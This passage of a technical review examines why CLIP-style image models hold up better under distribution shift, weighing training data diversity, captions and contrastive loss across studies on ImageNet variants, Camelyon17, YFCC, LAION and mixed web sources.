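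A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses puts it above the line. In their Gaussian model with a slope of 0.7, the classifier that scores 97.7% on the original data and 91.9% on the shifted data would fall to 73.9% and 71.0% if it guessed at random on half of the inputs. A model on the line with 73.9% original accuracy would score only 67.3% on the shifted data, so the classifier would gain 3.7 points of effective robustness while losing 21 points of shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, and ask that a useful intervention raise both.

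### The ImageNet test sets and CLIP's results

Most of the evidence on web-trained image models uses five shifted versions of ImageNet:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the procedure that produced the original test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes.
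- ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, in unusual rotations and from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line does not fit this pattern, and several later comparisons leave the dataset out.

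In 2020, before CLIP, the gains on these shifts were small. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, many of them trained specifically for robustness, and found that only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, had −0.23 despite using 300 times as much data as a standard model. A model could also rise above the line without extra data. On ImageNet-R, one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input reached 22.7 points, compared with 29.1 for the best model with extra data.

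Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on these five datasets and two collections of video frames. Averaged over the seven, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. Every zero-shot CLIP model lay far above the trend of the ImageNet models, with a much larger effective robustness than earlier work had found. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) plots the same comparison for the average of the five image datasets, and the CLIP models are again well above the baseline.

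Part of the advantage comes from how CLIP handles class names. One of the video datasets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model's prediction of baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver counts as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing the class names to suit each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it on a few datasets. This gain does not come from the visual features the model learned.

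### Why these results seemed to support the claim about web data

More data from the same source does not raise effective robustness. Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet images per class by factors of up to 32, and in another experiment cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the ImageNet-V2 line. Adding data from other sources sometimes puts a model above the line, and CLIP's data came from all over the web.

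The invariance explanation predicts this, since only a second source can reveal which cues vary. Miller and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the wildlife cameras, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, so pretraining on it may make a model less sensitive to the angle of a new camera. Satellite images are always taken from above, which might be why ImageNet pretraining didn't move models off the line of those trained from scratch.

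But the coverage explanation predicts the same pattern, because more ImageNet photographs add hardly any sketches to the training data, while a web corpus adds many. Miller and colleagues note that, in their Gaussian model, a pretrained model could lie above the line if its pretraining data contained information about Δ, the direction of the shift. Sketches in the pretraining data would provide that information for a test on sketches.

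CLIP's effective robustness may also have come simply from not training on ImageNet, and so not learning correlations specific to it, as Radford and colleagues expected of zero-shot models. Miller and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and its re-creation, CIFAR-10.2, without any training on CIFAR-10. These classifiers were above the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. Two CLIP models, also used zero-shot, were only slightly above the usual line and below the ImageNet classifiers. Web diversity can't explain the ImageNet classifiers' position, because ImageNet is far less diverse than CLIP's training data. The comparison covers only one pair of datasets and a mild shift, but it shows that a position above the line does not have to come from diverse data.

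Comparisons of finished models can show that CLIP does better on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, but not why, because CLIP differs from the baseline models in several ways at once: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the contrastive loss and the use of text to classify. Separating these factors requires experiments that change one at a time.

### The choice of original test set

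An ImageNet model's accuracy on ImageNet measures how well it does on data like its training data, but the ImageNet test set is already somewhat different from CLIP's training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that this biases the comparison. To show this, they trained one group of models on ImageNet and another, using CLIP's method, on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image–text pairs. They then replaced ImageNet's test set as the original test set with one made from held-out YFCC pictures, which they labelled automatically by matching captions with ImageNet class names.

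The line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis and ImageNet-V2 accuracy was on the vertical. The order reversed when YFCC accuracy was on the horizontal axis. Each group looked more robust when the original test set came from the other group's data, because its accuracy on that test set was lower and so the baseline predicted lower ImageNet-V2 accuracy for it.

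Their remedy is to control for both accuracies. With *x* for accuracy on the first original test set and *y* for accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*),

where expit is the inverse of logit. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. They repeated the comparison with models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, an open collection of image–text pairs from the web. The table gives the average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points.

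| Training data | ImageNet as the only original test set | Two original test sets |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard image classifiers. This is too strong as a claim about what the models learned. If each group of models follows its own straight trend in the three-dimensional plot, and the two trends are parallel, then both trends lie in a common plane, whatever caused the distance between them. Both groups would then have zero effective robustness even if web data had made one of them drop every spurious feature.

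The models trained on mixtures of two datasets provide a better test because geometry doesn't guarantee that they lie on the same plane. Their effective robustness was also near zero (0.16 on average for ImageNet with LAION), as it was for most models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and kept out of the fit. The clearest exception was a group of OpenCLIP models, openly available versions of CLIP, trained on LAION. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, still well above zero.

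Results on individual test sets are the most useful evidence in the dispute between invariance and coverage. Before the correction, the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION had a much larger advantage over the baseline on drawings and artworks (39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch) than on photographs (6.9 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-V2). Across the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation in accuracy on sketches (R² of 0.281), while ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on held-out LAION pictures together explained most of it (0.937). The held-out pictures presumably include many drawings, so a model's accuracy on them would help predict its accuracy on sketches. This fits the coverage explanation well, though a model that had learned style-independent features from LAION could produce the same results.

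Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be applied to the original CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released. The method also assumes that the original test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted ones. They concede, too, that the shifted test sets may no longer be new to models trained on web-scale data.

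### Camelyon17 and inverse correlations

The most important exception to accuracy on the line for medicine is Camelyon17-WILDS, in which a model classifies small patches of tissue from several hospitals by whether they contain tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, which has its own staining and imaging procedures. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between accuracy on the original hospitals and accuracy on the new one.

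Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the original hospitals rose.

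The range of accuracies on the original hospitals was narrow, so they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushes the members of a group to rely on different features. This made it obvious that accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the original hospitals rose. In several cases, both rose together until accuracy on the new hospital peaked, and only then did it start to fall.

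The Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Replace the random shift with one that reverses a cue. Let shape and colour be two measurements that average +1 for the positive label and −1 for the negative one, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and let colour change sign in the shifted data. These figures are again simple arithmetic and not published results:

| Weight on shape : weight on colour | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
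|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 : 1 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 : 1 | 92% | 50% |

The best classifier on the original data is the worst of the three on the shifted data. The line disappears because the shift is now along a direction that the classifiers use, whereas the theorem behind the line assumes a direction unrelated to them. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a spurious feature lowers the error on the original data but raises it on the shifted data if the shift is large enough.

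Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of which models they compared. When the team kept only the layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a nearly vertical band, as in an earlier study that had reported no trade-off. Researchers who always keep the version with the highest original accuracy discard the models that would reveal the trade-off. In further experiments with ordinary training methods, the team found some degree of inverse correlation in four of five other datasets.

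Miller and colleagues anticipated some of the objection. They present Camelyon17 as an exception and say that not all shifts produce linear trends. They also say that researchers shouldn't work only on original accuracy. Their advice to select models by original accuracy applies where the linear trend holds. Teney and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance whether it will hold for a new task, which seems right. But they say they can't estimate how common inverse correlations are. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 came from last layers trained specifically to differ from one another, which is evidence that a trade-off is possible there, but not that ordinary training usually leads to one.

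They doubt that larger datasets will remove the problem, because collecting more pictures in the same way covers more of the rare combinations but doesn't increase their share of the data. This agrees with the arithmetic on pooled data above.

### Whether the test sets contain misleading cues

The line tends to hold where the shift does not reverse a cue, so the datasets that produce the neatest lines may be poor tests of spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism of existing benchmarks, including the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS. The test images in that dataset are several years newer than the training images, but they do not reverse the correlations found in training, so a model could rely heavily on those correlations and still do well. ImageNet-V2 is presumably an even weaker test, because its makers tried to reproduce the original dataset, including its spurious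 correlations.

Work on predicting accuracy suggests the same. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for estimating models' accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on datasets in which a class is strongly correlated with another attribute. For comparison, the paper also splits PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes) by class, which gives subgroups without a strong spurious correlation. On these subgroups, the estimates ranked the models fairly well, with an average rank correlation between 0.64 and 0.79. The paper infers that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

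Averaging can hide a failure even when the test set contains misleading examples. As *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes, average accuracy may be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low. Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a shifted test set show an animal against a misleading background. One model scores 80% on the ordinary pictures and 70% on the misleading ones, for an average of 79.5%. Another scores 84% and 20%, for an average of 80.8%. The second model looks slightly better, and a scatter plot of averages would not show that it relies on the background.

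A result on satellite images partly answers this objection. Miller and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on its worst region of the world instead of a plain average, and the line still had an R² of 0.984. So a precise trend does not always come from averaging over groups. However, a region can mix pictures in which a cue misleads with others, so the same averaging could take place within the worst region. The ImageNet shifts are still useful even though they lack reversed cues. A hospital or a wildlife survey may well face new cameras and changed lighting more often than a reversed correlation, and the line helps forecast accuracy under such changes.

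A variation on the coloured digits shows that the results of a test of spurious features depend on which environments it includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts with three environments, in which colour has a correlation of +90%, +80% and −90% with the label, and adds a fourth. When the fourth had a correlation of +70%, the baseline methods' worst accuracy remained far below their median. When it had a correlation of −80%, which is also reversed, the two were much closer together.

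## Controlled experiments: training data or training objective

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers that might explain CLIP's effective robustness. They tested four themselves: the source of the images, the captions, the text prompts and the contrastive loss. For the fifth, training set size, they relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the line. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's architecture and size made no difference to the robustness of their CLIP models.

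### Captions and labels on the same images

Separating the effect of captions from that of images requires pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of the dataset lists their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that users had given the pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 of the 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures, each with its label and original text. The text includes the class name for 94% of the pictures, but it can be indirect, as in the title "A Phone Call at Night" for a picture of a payphone.

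They trained CLIP models from scratch on the pictures and their text, and classifiers with the same image network on the pictures and their labels. On the full dataset, the classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the CLIP model 31.5%. They also trained both kinds of model on parts of the dataset, so models of similar accuracy can be compared. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Share of the dataset | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
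|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 30 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions | 100 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 40 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 100 | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels | 60 | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

Compared with label-trained models of similar accuracy, the caption-trained model did slightly better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on sketches. Fang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. The result is less informative for sketches, because a benefit from captions would be hard to see at 2.7% accuracy.

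Half a million captions may be too few to teach a network much about language, so Fang and colleagues took the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image network to match it. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text network fixed, but it did not raise effective robustness.

They also replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, so the text held no more information than a label. Accuracy rose to 50.5%, about the same as the classifier's, so the caption-trained model's low accuracy came from the captions, not from CLIP's training method. A model trained this way on all of ImageNet reached 76.6% accuracy and was no more robust than an ordinary classifier.

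### Prompts and contrastive losses

Next, Fang and colleagues varied the text prompts of a trained CLIP model in over a hundred experiments. They tried the original templates, bare class names and class names surrounded by random words, and used different synonyms and up to 80 templates per class. The choice of prompt changed accuracy considerably. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does.

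To test the contrastive loss without text, Fang and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet images alone. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image and trains a network to recognise which copies belong together. SimCLR and several related methods showed little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, showed more, though still much less than CLIP. The difference suggests that the training method can have some effect even when the images stay the same, but Fang and colleagues leave the reason open.

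### The YFCC experiment

These results leave open the possibility that captions help only when the images are varied enough. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, whose pictures also come from Flickr and on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They used almost no language:

1. They started from a network that had trained on the YFCC pictures with SimCLR, without any text.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If exactly one class matched, the picture got that label; otherwise they discarded it. This left 1.7 million pictures, or 11.4% of the total.
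3. They trained the network as an ordinary classifier on these labels.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The classifier was slightly less accurate than CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Interpolating between the label-trained models in the earlier table gives an estimate of how much the image source contributed. A model trained on ImageNet-Captions that scored 35.7% on ImageNet would average about 14% on the four shifts listed there, or less with ImageNet-A included. The YFCC classifier scored 18.8%. The comparison is rough because the two models have different architectures, but a gap of four or five points is large for models at this level of accuracy.

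Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost exclusively determines CLIP's robustness. They argue that language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied, unlabelled images.

The experiment is good evidence that a network doesn't need to learn from full captions to become more robust. It is weaker evidence about the contrastive loss, because SimCLR also uses one. To rule out a combined effect of contrastive training and YFCC pictures, we would need a model trained on those pictures without a contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled pictures, but it reached only about 6% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

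### Whether diversity is the reason

Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a "more diverse" training distribution, but this is an interpretation, because they compared whole datasets and did not measure diversity. YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet-Captions in many ways. It has about thirty times as many pictures and covers subjects outside the ImageNet classes. ImageNet's makers chose pictures as examples of particular classes, whereas YFCC-15M required only that a picture have an English title or description. YFCC-15M also covers the ImageNet classes very unevenly, with 280,351 matched pictures for the most common class and one for the rarest.

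Both datasets come from Flickr, so YFCC's advantage cannot come from drawing on more websites. A single site can still contain many environments, because its users live in different countries, use different cameras and have different habits. The result is therefore compatible with both invariance and coverage. Fang and colleagues did not count sketches, unusual viewpoints or misleading backgrounds in either dataset.

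Comparisons among larger datasets have the same limitation. *Robust multimodal models have outlier features and encode more concepts* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) measured the effective robustness of downloaded CLIP models, averaged over five ImageNet shifts. With a ResNet-50 as the image network, effective robustness was 7 points for the model trained on YFCC-15M, 14 for CC-12M (about 12 million image–text pairs from the web) and 21 for OpenAI's 400 million pairs. The number of pictures does not explain why CC-12M gave twice the effective robustness of YFCC-15M, because CC-12M has fewer. With one of the larger image networks, going from 400 million LAION pairs to 2 billion added only 2 points.

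CC-12M draws on many websites instead of one, but it may also contain more drawings and product pictures. Crabbé and colleagues credit the "quality and diversity" of the data, two properties that these comparisons do not separate.

One experiment varied diversity directly. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (NeurIPS 2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues selected LAION pictures whose captions matched the definition of an ImageNet class. Loosening the matching threshold made the pictures within each class more varied. With the number of pictures held at about 450,000, CLIP models trained on the more varied sets were less biased towards common classes. However, a looser threshold presumably also lets in more pictures with the wrong class. Bias towards common classes is also a different problem from distribution shift, since a model could recognise common and rare animals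 equally well and still rely on the grass.

### Ordinary classifiers trained on web images

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, supply much of the comparison missing from the YFCC experiment. They also object that its accuracies were low, so Fang and colleagues relied on the linear trend to extend their conclusions to more accurate models, and such trends may not continue. To reach high accuracy with little data, Feuer and colleagues limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes and built JANuS, a dataset of pictures from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC that all have both captions and labels. They labelled the LAION and YFCC pictures by searching the accompanying text, much as Fang and colleagues had done.

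They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on these pictures, using either CLIP's loss with captions or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, with labels. CLIP's loss gave no advantage at any dataset size, and the cross-entropy models did better above about half a million pictures. The table shows results for the cross-entropy models only. Shifted accuracy is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

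| Training pictures | Approximate number | Original accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages, 100 classes | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet and LAION, 100 classes | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC pictures | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

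The two models trained on 1.2 million pictures provide the most useful comparison. The JANuS model was trained without captions or a contrastive loss, and it was about 5 points less accurate on the original test set and 15 points more accurate on the shifted ones. This supports Fang and colleagues' main conclusion with much more accurate models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because JANuS has about ten times as many pictures of each of the 100 classes. But more pictures per class should normally raise accuracy on the original test set too, and here it was lower.

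On these 100 classes, the classifier trained on 2.4 million pictures was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs. CLIP's other pairs may still have been useful, because it can classify pictures of subjects that JANuS leaves out, whereas Feuer and colleagues collected data specifically for the classes in the test.

Feuer and colleagues disagree with the claim that almost nothing besides the data matters. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the older network VGG-16 scored 25% on sketches and the more recent VOLO scored 55%. Feuer and colleagues argue that some new architectures no longer follow the linear trend. The disagreement is partly about the measure, because they mostly report average accuracy on shifted data, which rises when a new architecture moves a model up that trend line, while effective robustness stays the same.

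Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models. With fewer than 400 million training examples, they found no reliable advantage for CLIP's loss on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on dog breeds alone. CLIP-style models had an advantage on the study's 100 varied classes. Above 400 million examples, the researchers saw signs of an advantage but had too few comparable models to tell.

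### How rich captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, disagree more directly. They prove that the contrastive loss and detailed captions can make a model more robust even when the images stay the same.

Their first result concerns a simplified world of cows on grass. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The animal's appearance, *c*, averages *y* and varies with standard deviation σ. The background, *g*, averages +1 or −1 with very little variation, and in training its average equals *y* in a share *p* of the pictures, where *p* is close to 1. In the test, the background is unrelated to the label. For linear networks trained with a simplified contrastive loss, the similarity between a picture and the prompt for class *y*′ is approximately

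*y*′ · [ (1 + σ²) *c* + (2*p* − 1) *g* ].

With σ = 1 and *p* near 1, appearance has twice the weight of the background. The model correctly classifies 69% of pictures with misleading backgrounds and 93% of pictures whose backgrounds agree with the label, for an average of 81%. No model could exceed 85% on this task. Under the same conditions, an ordinary classifier correctly classifies at most a third of the pictures with misleading backgrounds and at most two thirds of all pictures.

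The σ² in the first weight comes from the captions. To match a picture of a cow with its own caption rather than another cow's, the model has to represent what makes this cow look different. If the captions only mention "cow", σ² disappears from the formula. Appearance and background then have nearly equal weight, and accuracy on misleading pictures falls to 50%. With detailed captions, the model still uses the background, but less than an ordinary classifier does.

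The second result is more relevant to web data. In Xue and colleagues' example, pictures labelled "tree" almost always show green leaves, but leafless trees appear in the background of pictures of wolves. A classifier trained only on the label "wolf" learns nothing about trees from these pictures. If the captions mention the trees, a model trained with CLIP can learn from the same pictures that trees need not be green. Captions would then give a model more counterexamples to use. This effect depends on both the data and the training method, so there may be no single answer to which one causes robustness.

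The theorem requires many classes when the spurious feature is strong. Suppose the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the true feature, and both appear in other classes' pictures at a third of their usual strength. By my arithmetic on the published condition, perfect test accuracy then requires about 3,600 classes if the captions mention everything. With 20,000 classes, it is enough for captions to mention each incidental feature about 18% of the time. An ordinary classifier gets at most 60% accuracy in this case, however many classes there are.

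The experiments on real images provide much weaker support than the theorems. In the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of OpenAI's CLIP networks, which they kept fixed, so both training methods started from features that CLIP had already learned. The models trained with CLIP's loss did better on shifted data than the ordinary classifiers' trend predicted from their original accuracy. But their original accuracy was lower, so the two groups had about the same accuracy on shifted data. In another experiment, they trained CLIP models from scratch and found that robustness fell when the loss no longer contrasted pictures with captions from the same class. This supports their proposed mechanism, but the experiment does not compare training on captions with training on labels.

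Fang and colleagues did make that comparison, training from scratch, and found almost no difference. This suggests that ordinary web text provides little of the benefit at that scale, but it doesn't refute the theorems, since Flickr titles may not describe the pictures in enough detail. Fang and colleagues' result for templates agrees with Xue and colleagues' own prediction that captions identical to labels give no gain.

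Xue and colleagues also argue that training a classifier on labels undoes the benefit, even if it starts from CLIP's features. Crabbé and colleagues did find that fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on ImageNet cut its effective robustness from 21 points to 8. But the YFCC classifier also learned from labels, and it was about as robust as CLIP. Its training images came from YFCC, so the fine-tuned model may have lost robustness because it was trained on ImageNet images, not because it was trained on labels.

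Wen and colleagues also credit descriptive captions and the training task, but for a different kind of robustness. They measured how strongly a model's accuracy on a class depends on how often the class appears in training. More descriptive captions weakened this dependence. CLIP's batches also weakened it, because each batch includes only some of the classes, so rare classes don't always compete with all the common ones. Ordinary classifiers became similarly balanced when Wen and colleagues gave them a random subset of classes at each step. Wen and colleagues accept the earlier explanation that robustness to distribution shift comes from diverse data, so their results do not contradict those of Fang and colleagues.

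### Later comparisons on the same web images

Two 2025 studies trained image-only models and CLIP on the same web images. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a web dataset, and the same image network for both methods. The image-only method was DINO, which trains a network to give consistent outputs for different views of an image. The study then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features.

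| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 10 million DataComp pairs | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| DINO, the same pictures | 66.4 | 53.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| Official DINO, trained on ImageNet | 76.1 | 65.5 |

The two DataComp models lost about 13 points each. Liu and colleagues say this agrees with Fang and colleagues, but the agreement means little because the test could hardly have detected a difference in robustness between the two models. Among the official models in the same table, OpenAI's CLIP and a DINO model trained only on ImageNet both lost 10.6 points, which suggests that training the final classifier on ImageNet removed most of CLIP's usual advantage.

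Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP tends to group pictures by object type even when their styles differ, while DINO responds more to colour and style. The training method might therefore matter more for sketches and paintings than for the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-V2. Kempf and colleagues did find that CLIP outperformed supervised classifiers trained on the same mixtures of domains.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made the comparison at a much larger scale, with 2 billion web pictures and networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters. With 5 billion or more parameters, the image-only models could exceed CLIP's average score on questions about pictures, and they were competitive on standard tests of classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Image-only models trained on ImageNet did worse and did not improve with size.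 This is strong evidence that web pictures can produce good general-purpose features without captions. But these tests measure overall performance, not how much accuracy a model loses under a shift, so they support the 2022 conclusion about robustness only indirectly.

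## Controlled experiments: adding, mixing and removing image domains

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images by comparing whole datasets. Other researchers have since changed the training data more selectively, by mixing web sources in known proportions, removing particular images, or adding one style at a time.

### Mixing web sources

If a variety of sources makes CLIP robust, a model trained on two web sources should be at least as robust as one trained on the better source alone. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six collections of image–text pairs. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network from scratch on each collection. They varied the number of pairs and the length of training so that they could plot, for each collection, a line of accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on shifted test sets.

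| Collection | Origin | Pairs (millions) | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 | none |
| LAION | web pages from 2014 to 2021 | 15 | ImageNet-R |
| Shutterstock | a stock-image site | 15 | ImageNet-Sketch (best), ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | an unspecified set of web pages | 12 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit communities | 12 | ObjectNet (best) |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 | none |

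The six lines were almost the same on ImageNet-V2. They differed on the other shifts, and no collection was the most robust on all of them. The coverage explanation fits this pattern well, since presumably a stock-image site sells many illustrations and Reddit users post many casual photographs of household objects.

Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION, first keeping the total at 15 million pairs. An equal mixture gave a line between those of the two sources, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the equal 15-million mixture, even though that set included all the LAION pairs, which had produced the better line on their own. Mixtures of more sources also gave intermediate results.

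Effective robustness compares accuracy on shifted data with ImageNet accuracy, so it can be "diluted" even when accuracy on shifted data rises. For example, adding Flickr photographs to LAION could raise both accuracies but raise ImageNet accuracy by more, which would put the model on a lower line in a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy.

In a further experiment that is more informative about the mechanism, Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on YFCC and another on LAION, then averaged the two models' scores for each class. The averaged predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture. The same was true of six models, each trained on one of the six collections. Neither model in the YFCC–LAION pair was trained on both sources, so neither could have learned which cues vary between them. If joint training had led a network to drop cues that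 vary between Flickr and the wider web, the jointly trained model should have been more robust than the averaged pair, at least on shifts where relying on those cues causes errors. It was not, which is evidence against the invariance explanation for these sources and tests.

Their mathematical model shows why a mixture might behave like an average. Each dataset has a direction θ, which describes how the measurements differ between the two classes, and a signal-to-noise ratio ρ. Training recovers the direction of the training data plus some random error. Let θ₁ and ρ₁ describe the original test set and θ₂ and ρ₂ the shifted one. On the probit scale, the models then lie on a line through the point for random guessing, with

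slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ).

The slope doesn't depend on the amount of data or the training algorithm. Training on *n*ₐ examples from source A and *n*ᵦ from source B replaces θ with the weighted average

(*n*ₐθₐ + *n*ᵦθᵦ) / (*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ),

and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting slope always lies between the slopes of the two sources.

For example, suppose the measurements are shape and texture, and the two test sets have the same signal-to-noise ratio. In the original test set both measurements are equally informative, so θ₁ = (1, 1). In the sketches only shape is informative, so θ₂ = (1, 0). Source A has the direction (1, 1) and source B has (1, 0.5), so an equal mixture has (1, 0.75). The formula gives slopes of 0.71 for A, 0.81 for the mixture and 0.94 for B. A model with 84% accuracy on the original test set would therefore score 76% on the sketches if trained on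 A, 79% if trained on the mixture and 83% if trained on B.

This model can't show whether a deep network could do better, because training in the model only averages. Texture drops out only if its weights in the two sources cancel. The comparison with averaged predictions is stronger evidence because it used real networks, which could in principle have behaved differently.

These results are evidence against using the number of sources as a measure of diversity. LAION and YFCC together draw on at least as many websites as LAION alone, yet models trained on the mixture were less robust on ImageNet-R than models trained only on LAION. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a single site, did better on sketches than models trained on LAION, which covers a large part of the web. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling at random from every available source does not produce a better dataset,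 and recommend testing each source separately.

A defender of the invariance explanation could reply that a data collection is not the same thing as an environment. LAION already mixes a great many websites, so adding Flickr may contribute few new correlations while reducing the share of everything else. This reply is reasonable, but it means that testing the explanation requires measuring how the cues vary, not just counting websites.

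LAION is also a filtered sample of the web. Its makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each picture matched its text, and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.3. In the same mathematical model, Nguyen and colleagues prove that filtering data with a more robust model makes the model trained on that data more robust. They caution that this doesn't fully justify the LAION procedure. Still, some of the robustness of LAION-trained models may come from the filter rather than the diversity of the web.

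### Removing close matches to the test images

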